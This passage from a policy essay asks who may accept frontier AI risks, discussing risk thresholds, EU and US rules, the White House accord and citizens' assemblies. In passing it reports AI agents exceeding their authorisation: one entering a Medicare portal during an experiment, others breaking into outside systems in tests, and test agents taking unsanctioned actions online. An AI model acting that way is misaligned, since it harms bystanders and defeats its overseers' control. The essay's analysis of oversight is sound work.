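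AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. The rule includes no estimate of how many novices would try, how many would succeed, or how many people would die.

Such a rule is attractive because evaluators can test it by setting a model tasks and scoring the results, although METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol show that this is harder than it sounds. Its weakness is that capability is only a rough proxy for risk. A model would get the same test scores in a world with many capable terrorists and poor defences as in one with few terrorists and good defences, but it would be more dangerous in the first.

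Koessler and colleagues would combine risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold that evaluators test for. A company can still run its own tests, but the threshold follows from the decision about acceptable risk, which a public authority could make.

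### Why AI risk estimates do not yet support such numbers

The middle step is the difficult one. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to add one chance in a million per year of a successful biological attack. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when analysts multiply a few uncertain inputs.

| Input | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year by people using the model | 0.1 | 1 |
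| Increase in an attempt's chance of success because of the model | 0.1 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop the user | 1% | 10% |
| Extra successful attacks expected per year | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

The optimist concludes that the model just meets the limit, while the pessimist finds that it exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000. Both can be reasonable, because their estimates of each input differ by a factor of only 10 or 100, and there is little evidence to settle any of them. Koessler and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the shortage of past incidents, the poor understanding of how AI systems fail, and the chance of dangers that nobody has thought of. They add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

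Aviation engineers also had to show that a very rare event is very rare, but they could measure how often each part fails and combine the results. With flight records alone, they would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one per billion hours. But if three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so nobody can calculate its failure rate this way.

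AI models can accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft. A million copies of a model running at once would complete three billion hours in about four months. But the copies share the same flaws, so they do not provide a million independent tests, and the developer may replace the model soon afterwards. Hours spent answering homework questions are also weak evidence of what the model would do with access to a hospital's network.

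The risk of lesser harms is easier to estimate. By the end of 2026, the public knew of several cases in which agents had broken into outside systems during training or tests. A regulator that collected every such case, and the number of hours agents had run with internet access, could estimate the rate of break-ins long before anyone could estimate the rate of catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues recommend gathering data on near misses and small-scale harm for much the same reason.

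They also warn that a strict numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. With inputs as uncertain as those in the table, an analyst could reach almost any estimate without lying. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them, and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the public authority without the kind of pass-or-fail figure it applies to aircraft manufacturers.

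### What later work has added

Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of managing AI risk. It lists unsolved problems and, by design, proposes no solutions. Several of the problems directly concern what a public authority would have to do.

Developers increasingly estimate marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. Each developer can choose its own baseline, such as its previous model, a rival's model or a world without AI. If every model is allowed to be 5 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases raise the risk by 63 per cent, although no single release looks alarming. Koessler and colleagues noted that a baseline which includes rivals' expected models could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues add that the total risk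 could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. A regulator could set one baseline for all developers, which may be the most useful thing it could do before reliable estimates exist.

They also ask how to judge a model that poses many risks, each acceptable on its own. A model might pass separate limits on cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation and still be too dangerous overall. Some engineering rules allow an increase in one risk if another falls by as much, but it is hard to see how less discrimination could make up for more bioterrorism. Discrimination and other violations of rights may not suit numerical limits.

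Ziosi and colleagues also point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that there may be few rules for this use. An authority that examined models only at release would have missed the one that entered the Medicare portal.

The review gives less support to regulators than Koessler and colleagues do. It notes that in aviation the FAA, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and suggests that similar consistency could help AI. But it says that developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public, not regulators, should work out how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms. Regulators would later help make companies apply their criteria consistently. That division of labour is realistic at present, but if it became permanent, regulators would be enforcing limits that others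 had chosen.

### Who decides under the current rules

Current AI laws mostly require a developer to write down its limits and keep to them, but let the developer decide what those limits are.

| Rule | Who sets the acceptable level | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, for comparison | The FAA | The FAA, which delegates some of the work to manufacturers | The FAA |
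| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The provider, in its own safety framework | The European Commission's AI Office, with independent external assessors in some cases | The provider; the Commission can restrict or remove a model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in a framework it must publish | The state receives reports and the attorney general can sue | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, in a framework it must publish | A new state office, with penalties sought by the attorney general | The developer |
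| White House accord | The company | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company |

The European Union has gone furthest. Developers of the most capable models can show that they meet the AI Act's duties by following the Code of Practice or in some other way. Under the Code, a provider defines its criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for people getting around its safeguards, and must explain why it released the model.

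Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so outsiders can at least raise concerns with a body that has the power to act (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

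These powers could eventually give the Commission control over the acceptable level of risk. If it rejected one provider's criteria as too lax, the others would learn roughly where the limit lay. But they would learn it through private correspondence and enforcement, and the public would still have no stated level to debate.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which partly addresses the gap that Ziosi and colleagues identify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.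 The known damage from the Medicare break-in was far below that threshold. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for a violation, but no state official approves a model before release.

Other California proposals would have used intermediaries. SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The private certifiers would have had a large part in setting the standard. AB 1405 would have regulated only the auditors of AI, through a state register and rules for their conduct.

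New York came closer to setting a public limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but it would have let a court decide that a developer had accepted too much risk. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law.

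The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, not a law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and hold itself to its own standard.

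On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. These steps may well improve safety, but none of them gives a public official the power to refuse a release.

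The accord also does not apply equally to all companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the head of Microsoft attended the same White House meeting but did not sign. The accord may still affect companies that did not sign it. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, which could matter if someone harmed by a model sued.

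### Industry influence

Critics of regulation often say that regulated firms end up writing the rules, and there is some evidence of this in AI. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a full federal framework that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Khan observes that OpenAI offered an approach when Washington was looking for one. The accord goes further, since its signatories will meet to develop standards that may later become law.

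Legislators need technical advice, and a company may propose good rules. But its influence can be hard to detect when the outcome depends on details such as the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the audit's scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Even an honest official who relied on such an audit might see only what the company wanted to show.

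Even a strict limit set by a public authority can fail to protect people if the company largely decides which failures count towards it, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault. It therefore did not class the fault as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic faults did not apply. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

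Defenders of regulation can point to the response to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States for twenty months, and Congress investigated and later tightened the rules on delegating safety certification to manufacturers. An AI developer that misjudges its own model faces no comparable authority in most of the world. Even where a public authority has the right to limit AI risks, that right achieves little without independent people who can check the risk calculations.

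### Missing expertise and the risks of public testing

Few governments have staff who can assess these risks. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit began work with 36 staff. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates to check the companies' estimates, which would take far more effort than reading a safety report. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

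This is a serious practical objection, but it does not give the developer the right to decide. The regulator's job in other industries is also usually less demanding than it may seem, because the company has to prove its case and the regulator only has to know enough to find the flaws in it. If a developer cannot explain to 36 competent officials why its model is safe enough, the regulator could treat that as a reason to refuse.

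Britain has tried to build its own expertise through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its work shows that testing by a public body can also impose risks. In test runs in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute was studying dangers to the public and had no product to sell, but nobody had asked any bystanders affected by those actions to accept the risk, just as OpenAI had not asked Services Australia.

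The institute still has a better claim to run such tests than a company does, because it answers to ministers and through them to Parliament, and its findings can help everyone. But its tests still expose people to risk, even though it is a public body with a good purpose. If an authority requires developers to isolate their experiments, seek outside approval for risky ones and report escapes promptly, it should accept the same duties for its own tests, and someone outside the testing team should decide when they may go ahead.

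### When a government declines to act

A public authority may also choose to leave companies alone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The US Justice Department's new task force on what the administration calls super intelligence reflects the same attitude. It will coordinate the prosecution of unlawful conduct and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

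A defender of the American government could say that this decision is as legitimate as any other. Voters elected a president who favours rapid development, and if public authorities have the right to decide, that right must include deciding in favour of the companies. Delaying the technology also harms people, as Bostrom's figures are meant to show.

An elected government may accept a risk on its citizens' behalf, and critics who respect its authority only when it regulates do not really believe in that authority. But to accept a risk meaningfully, a government has to know roughly what the risk is and say how much of it is tolerable. If it lets each company choose its own level, the companies are accepting the risk instead, and voters who dislike the result will find it hard to identify which decision to challenge.

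Public authorities already have some means of making a fuller decision. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Such consultation helps only if it can change the outcome, and it gives people a smaller role than citizens' assemblies would. Elections are a slower remedy. Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

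### Exposing people in other countries

Elections do not give a say to people who cannot vote in them. The company whose agent entered the Medicare portal is American, and Australians have no say in how the United States regulates it. Even if Congress created a strict licensing system after long public debate, Americans would be deciding for the whole world, though they make up only about 4 per cent of its population.

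Nuclear regulators face a milder form of this problem. In its 1983 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, nearly all of whom could vote in American elections. Koessler and colleagues think the area considered for AI may need to be unlimited, because companies offer their services worldwide and a cyberattack can reach any connected system. Every argument for the regulator's legitimacy is then weaker for people in other countries. A Kenyan affected by a model released in the US did not authorise the American regulator, may not know its reasons and will usually struggle to challenge it in court.

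International law has some rules for pollution and industrial accidents that cause harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for damage that a smelter's fumes had done to farms and forests in Washington State. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a reactor or similar project must notify neighbours the project could seriously affect and let their public comment, but it still makes the final decision. A similar duty for frontier AI would mean notifying almost every country, but it might at least have given Australia an earlier warning.

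Governments of large markets can also use access to their customers as leverage. A developer that wants European customers has to answer the European Commission's questions, wherever it trains its models. This gives Europeans some protection from decisions made in California, and people elsewhere may benefit if the developer makes the same changes everywhere. The Commission has much less leverage over a model that the developer never intends to sell in Europe. A country of 27 million people can also threaten to close its market, but losing that market would cost the company far less.

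The remaining possibility is for governments to decide together. The EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to the *Financial Times* report, and the open letter to its leaders supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Such a treaty body could set limits for all its members, which no single government has the authority to do. It would also be further than any national regulator from the people exposed to the risks, who would at best have elected the governments that appointed its members.

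## The view that representatives chosen from the affected public should decide

Supporters of the fifth view would leave the decision to a group much closer to the people exposed than a treaty body would be. They would choose members of the public, usually by lot, and give them time and expert help to decide, in what political scientists call a citizens' assembly. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites a count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to drug policy.

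Executives often speak for the public on such questions. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Altman may be right, since most countries accept some road deaths for the sake of cars. But other people would bear most of the harm, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to choose for them.

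### What makes someone a representative

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguishes several meanings of representation. A representative may be someone whom others have authorised to act for them, as a client authorises a lawyer, or someone who must answer to them afterwards, as a member of parliament answers to voters at the next election. Pitkin finds both ideas incomplete because they cover only how representation begins or ends, and not what a representative should do in between.

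People also call a body representative when it resembles the public. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* cites the French politician Mirabeau's well-known comparison, made in 1789, of a representative body to a map drawn to scale. Pitkin objects that we can hold people to account for what they do, but not for what they are like. A nurse may resemble other nurses in every respect and still represent them badly. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interests while remaining responsive to them, and a representative who goes against their wishes owes them an explanation.

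An assembly chosen by lot resembles the public most closely, if it is large enough. Suppose 55 per cent of the public hold some view, and one person in a thousand has an illness that puts them at unusual risk if hospital computers fail. The table shows how well purely random assemblies would reflect both facts.

| Members | Chance that fewer than half share the majority's view | Chance of including anyone with the illness |
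|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 10% |
| 447, the size of an assembly held in Taiwan in 2024 | 2% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | 63% |

Real assemblies represent the public less accurately than this because nobody has to take part. Organisers usually correct for age, sex and region, but people who distrust such exercises tend to stay at home, which is harder to correct for. Even a large assembly may miss the few people with the most to lose, so it would have to hear from them as witnesses.

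Selection by lot does less well on authorisation and accountability, because the people who were not drawn did not choose the members and cannot dismiss them. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* similarly accuses Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who would replace elected politicians altogether, of "wringing the democracy out of" the democratic idea. The complaint is much weaker against an assembly that an elected legislature creates by law to consider a stated question and can later abolish. Voters would have authorised that assembly indirectly, and it could answer to them by publishing its reasons.

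Some people speak for a group without being elected or chosen by lottery. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that a person becomes an informal representative when an audience treats her as speaking for a group, even if she never sought the role and the group had no part in choosing her. One of Salkin's examples is Martin Luther King. Informal representatives can shape how outsiders understand what the group wants, and Salkin thinks this power brings duties to consult the people represented, to be open with them and to welcome their criticism. She also thinks such representatives can be vital to people whom formal institutions ignore, which would include Australians affected by American decisions about AI. Fulfilling these duties makes a campaigner or a former AI researcher a better spokesperson for the public, but it hardly entitles her to accept a risk for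 people who have no way to stop her.

### What earlier bodies could refuse

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared the work could produce a dangerous microbe. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's home city, halted the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a review board of fewer than ten residents. They included a doctor, an engineer and a nun, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA. The board heard scientists from both sides for several months. In January 1977 it unanimously advised the city to allow the research under stricter rules than the federal ones, and the council passed an ordinance along those lines the next month.

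The board could only advise the elected council, but the council could refuse to allow the experiments, which were on hold while the board worked. This gave Harvard's scientists a strong reason to explain themselves clearly. An official had picked the board's members, so they were not very representative of the city, although the board answered to the council. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, which suggests that the delay did the industry little lasting damage.

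Scientists who release modified mosquitoes face almost the same problem of consent as AI developers, because the mosquitoes can spread to people who did not agree to the release. In Florida, the company Oxitec wanted to release male mosquitoes engineered so that their offspring would die young, which would reduce the spread of disease. It first proposed the suburb of Key Haven. In votes in November 2016, about 57 per cent of voters in the county supported a trial, but about 65 per cent of those in Key Haven opposed it. The votes did not bind the area's elected mosquito-control board, but it dropped Key Haven and later approved other sites, where releases began in 2021.

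In 2019, the research project Target Malaria released modified mosquitoes in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso. It asked for individual consent only from people who took part directly, for example by letting researchers catch mosquitoes in their homes. For the release itself, it sought the acceptance of the village as a whole and approval from the national biosafety agency. The village could refuse the project, but its acceptance did not bind the state, and in August 2025 the country's military government ordered the project to stop.

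Emergency research is closer to the case of the patient in a coma. Since 1996 a US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed researchers to test treatments on people in life-threatening conditions without their consent. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, each patient must stand to benefit directly, and obtaining consent must be unfeasible. Before the study starts, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where they will work and from which the patients will come, and publish their plans and the risks. The communities cannot veto the study, however. An ethics committee decides whether to approve it, and the Food and Drug Administration must also clear it.

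Consultation does little for people who never hear about it. In one trial under this rule, ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients a blood substitute called PolyHeme. People could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but only if they knew about the trial. Within 30 days, 13.4 per cent of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. Chance could explain the difference, but the product never reached the market.

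In each of these cases, individuals lost their veto, but someone outside the project could still say no. Nobody outside OpenAI could have refused the experiment that entered the Medicare portal. A frontier developer would also struggle to meet the American rule's requirement that each person exposed benefit directly, at least for bystanders.

### Public input run by AI companies

AI companies have asked the public for its views several times. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to shape technology, ran one exercise with OpenAI and another with Anthropic.

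| | With OpenAI | With Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region | About 1,000 Americans |
| Question | What they wanted to make sure of in making AI safe for the public | Which principles a chatbot should follow |
| What the company agreed to | To join a discussion and respond to the report | No duty to use the principles in its products |
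| What followed | A short written response from OpenAI | An experimental model trained on the principles |

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise with OpenAI, in which participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. CIP's staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote the five that ranked highest. The top statement was a worry about relying too much on systems that people do not understand, and the bottom one was a call to drop regulation and let AI "run wild". Participants cared more about oversight and governance than about any particular danger, although the organisers had designed the exercise to find out which dangers to test for.

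Six participants then met OpenAI, and one said, "We need a voice for the voiceless." CIP had found the six by contacting the first few volunteers and checking that they were serious. The 1,000 resembled the American public, but these six were closer to Salkin's informal representatives, since they spoke for the public mainly because OpenAI listened to them in that role. OpenAI agreed in its response that reliance on AI needed more testing, but it mostly described work already under way and named no decision that the public would make.

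The exercise with Anthropic had a more tangible result. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, setting out the values it wants the model to have, a small internal team had drafted it with advice from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore also advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, and she says the programme fell far short of what a company with that reach could support.

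Companies also influence which kinds of public input people study. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says that research on AI and democracy focuses on random selection and deliberation, and that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund such research. Funding research is not improper, but a company can easily support an assembly whose advice it may ignore.

The journalist Garrison Lovely raises a more basic objection in his newsletter *Obsolete*, that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. He calls the Anthropic exercise little more than "market research", because the company alone decides whether to use the answers. In his view, any legitimate democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such systems at all.

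The exercise with OpenAI is an almost literal example of his point. Before the vote, CIP removed statements it could not act on, and the example it gives is "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The rule was reasonable for CIP's purpose, which was to find risks that researchers could measure, and CIP had announced its criteria in advance. But people who held this view had no way to express it in the vote, so the list of what Americans wanted could not have included a wish for no AI.

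Lovely goes further and doubts that any public would choose to build machines designed to replace its labour. He may be right, but he offers no more evidence than Häggström does for his similar guess. The objection does not depend on Lovely being right, because people can be entitled to decide even if nobody knows what they will choose.

A company cannot be expected to hold a vote on whether it should exist, so a public authority would have to hold it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a randomly selected council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Few developers would give up that business, so the council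 would have real power over companies, but it could not stop them from building a model it considered too dangerous. Experts from government and industry would write the members' training materials, which would give companies a chance to influence members' beliefs before they decide anything.

### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement raises the question that Lovely says is missing. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

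Developers now proceed unless somebody stops them. Under the statement, they would have to wait until scientists agreed that proceeding was safe and the public agreed to it. This fits Asveld's division of labour between experts and the public.

The statement does not say how strong the buy-in must be, whose it must be or how anyone would measure it. If it means the support of two-thirds of the world's people, the condition could be met even if every American and every citizen of the European Union objected, since together they make up less than a tenth of the world's population. Requiring a majority in every country would bring back the stalemate. Even if each of 193 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 14 per cent.

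The phrase seems to require at least a clear majority among people who have had a fair chance to learn what the developers propose. The companies could not run the process, and they would have to abide by a refusal. The public would also need to be able to reverse its decision if the evidence changed. A single vote at the end would not satisfy Hansson, who wants people to help shape the alternatives.

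The signatories also have a problem of representation, since nobody elected them to demand a ban. If Bostrom is right about the deaths that superintelligence could prevent, people would also die because of a ban. The signatories can answer that they are only asking for a public decision. But until the public decides, the ban would be in force without the public buy-in that the statement requires for lifting it.

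### Fear, ignorance and deliberation

Some people think the public should not decide such questions. A columnist on the conservative website Townhall argues that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. The columnist also argues that most people cannot imagine much beyond what already exists, and that voting gives a decision legitimacy without making it competent. On this view, companies already answer to customers, who reward useful products and punish bad ones, and to governments, which regulate the effects.

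The distinction between legitimacy and competence is sound, and supporters of assemblies should accept that a majority can be wrong. The argument from the market is much weaker. Customers can punish a company for a bad product by no longer buying it, but a Medicare patient who uses no AI cannot. The column also accepts that democracy should settle who holds power and how far that power reaches, and deciding to expose millions of people to a serious risk is surely a use of power.

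A decision in South Korea in 2017 was a good test of whether voters would let fear decide. A president who had campaigned against nuclear power had to choose whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. The government suspended construction and promised to follow the advice of a representative group of citizens. In a survey at the start, about 37 per cent of the public wanted to resume construction, 28 per cent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and a final three-day meeting, 59.5 per cent of the 471 citizens who took part voted to resume. A smaller majority of them wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The government accepted the result and resumed construction.

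These citizens had the power to stop a technology that many people fear. They distinguished between two reactors and nuclear power in general, as the Cambridge board had distinguished between research with and without extra safeguards. Both cases count against the claim that lay people reject whatever frightens them. Neither proves that an assembly would approve frontier AI, and a refusal would not show that the assembly was ignorant or afraid. The participants in both cases also had weeks or months to study the subject, unlike voters in an ordinary referendum.

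Taiwan's 2024 assembly dealt with AI directly, after criminals had used it to fake the faces of well-known people in fraudulent adverts. Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, says the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people who matched the population. They talked in groups of ten, and a member had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go further. According to Tang, 85 per cent of members supported the final proposals and the other 15 per cent could live with them. Tang also says that several parties backed the plan in the legislature, and that impersonation adverts then fell by 94 per cent within a year. These results are promising, but they come from one of the organisers, and fraud is an easier subject than superintelligence because nearly everybody wants less fraud.

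Assemblies are also too slow to have responded to the agent in the Medicare portal. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. An assembly could also decide in advance whether, and under what conditions, a developer may run agents with weakened safeguards on the live internet, and leave engineers to judge whether a particular run meets those conditions. Members would have to judge what risk is acceptable, but they would not need to understand every test.

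### A global assembly on the pace of AI

None of these bodies represented people in other countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly that would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They had already argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). The new essay adds a reason rival companies and states might want such a body.

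Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only if he expects someone else to leave. The stag represents a slower pace that leaves time to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

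Suppose that a share of a stag is worth four times as much as a hare, and that hunters who lose the stag get nothing. A hunter should stay if he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that everyone else will. If there are five others who decide independently, he has to be at least 76 per cent sure that each will stay. If he is only 70 per cent sure, the chance that all five stay is 17 per cent, and he should leave. A modest increase in trust can therefore persuade the hunters to stay without anyone forcing them.

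According to Landemore and Tang, that trust requires both a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies could do the verifying, but the companies hire them and set the thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their findings. The same doubt applies to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding. It is meant to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, and Austin points out that no public agency would supervise it.

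Randomly chosen citizens have some advantages as witnesses. They have no career in the industry, and nobody can bribe or lobby them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 180 members from India, 170 from China, 40 from the United States and three from Australia, so no country could outvote the rest. But the members could not read a model's logs themselves, so they would be vouching for what evaluators told them. An American official might also reasonably wonder whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government. Both countries would need to trust whoever drew the lots and funded the assembly.

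Landemore and Tang do not think coercion is the way out of a stag hunt, so the assembly's influence would rest on assurance. In her August essay, Landemore had described how worldwide deliberation could produce a constitution for AI. She compared its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by flouting. She suggested that those who refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for buying chips. Such a body could embarrass a developer that ignored it, as METR could embarrass Anthropic, but it could not refuse permission for a training run.

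Landemore would ideally hold national assemblies and referendums first, then a global assembly convened by the United Nations. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make such deliberation central to international AI governance. Because this may take years, Landemore would start with a quick consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, followed by online discussions between people. ChatGPT alone had a billion monthly users by June, and no government can reach that many people at once.

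This shortcut would consult users and leave out most bystanders, who already have the weakest protection. It would also rely on the companies' models to summarise what people said about the companies. Landemore acknowledges that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the models may distort their views. She replies that many constitutions now considered legitimate were drafted without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. But those corrections often took more than a century, and she proposes the shortcut because there may be little time.

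A credible witness also helps only if governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. A government that would rather win has a reason to speed up when it sees proof that its rivals have slowed down. Landemore and Tang think both Washington and Beijing would gain more from a shared slowdown than from racing. But Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for superintelligence. If that is the American government's settled view, voters would have to change it before a global assembly could do much to slow the race.

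## How the answer differs for users, employees and bystanders

A global assembly might include a ChatGPT subscriber, an engineer at an AI company and a Medicare patient who has never used a chatbot. Each of the five views must include a position on whether these people's different relations to AI change who may accept its risks on their behalf.

EU radiation law treats patients, workers and the public differently. It sets no dose limit for patients, because a doctor must justify each scan by its benefit, and one abdominal CT scan can deliver a dose of about 10 millisieverts. A nuclear worker may normally receive up to 20 millisieverts a year at work, but a member of the public may receive only 1 from all regulated activities together. The usual defence of this gap is that workers know about the danger, earn a living from the work and can leave, while the public includes children and did not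 choose the exposure. That defence is weaker for a worker who has no other job available. It also covers only the worker. Once she tells her employer that she is pregnant, the employer must arrange her work so that the unborn child is unlikely to receive more than 1 millisievert during the rest of the pregnancy.

The table compares the groups exposed to frontier AI. It separates the staff of AI developers from people whose employers only use AI, because the two groups have little in common.

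| Group | Benefit | Information | Choice and exit | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The service itself | Product warnings, and published test results if they look for them | Can close the account | None; many pay the developer |
| Developers' staff | Salary, often shares | The best available, though it varies by job | Can resign, and many could find other work | High |
| Workers whose employer deploys AI | Perhaps easier work, perhaps a lost job | Whatever the employer passes on | Can object or resign, often at a high cost | Ordinary wages |
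| Bystanders | A share of any wider gains | Mostly news reports | None | None |

### What users agree to

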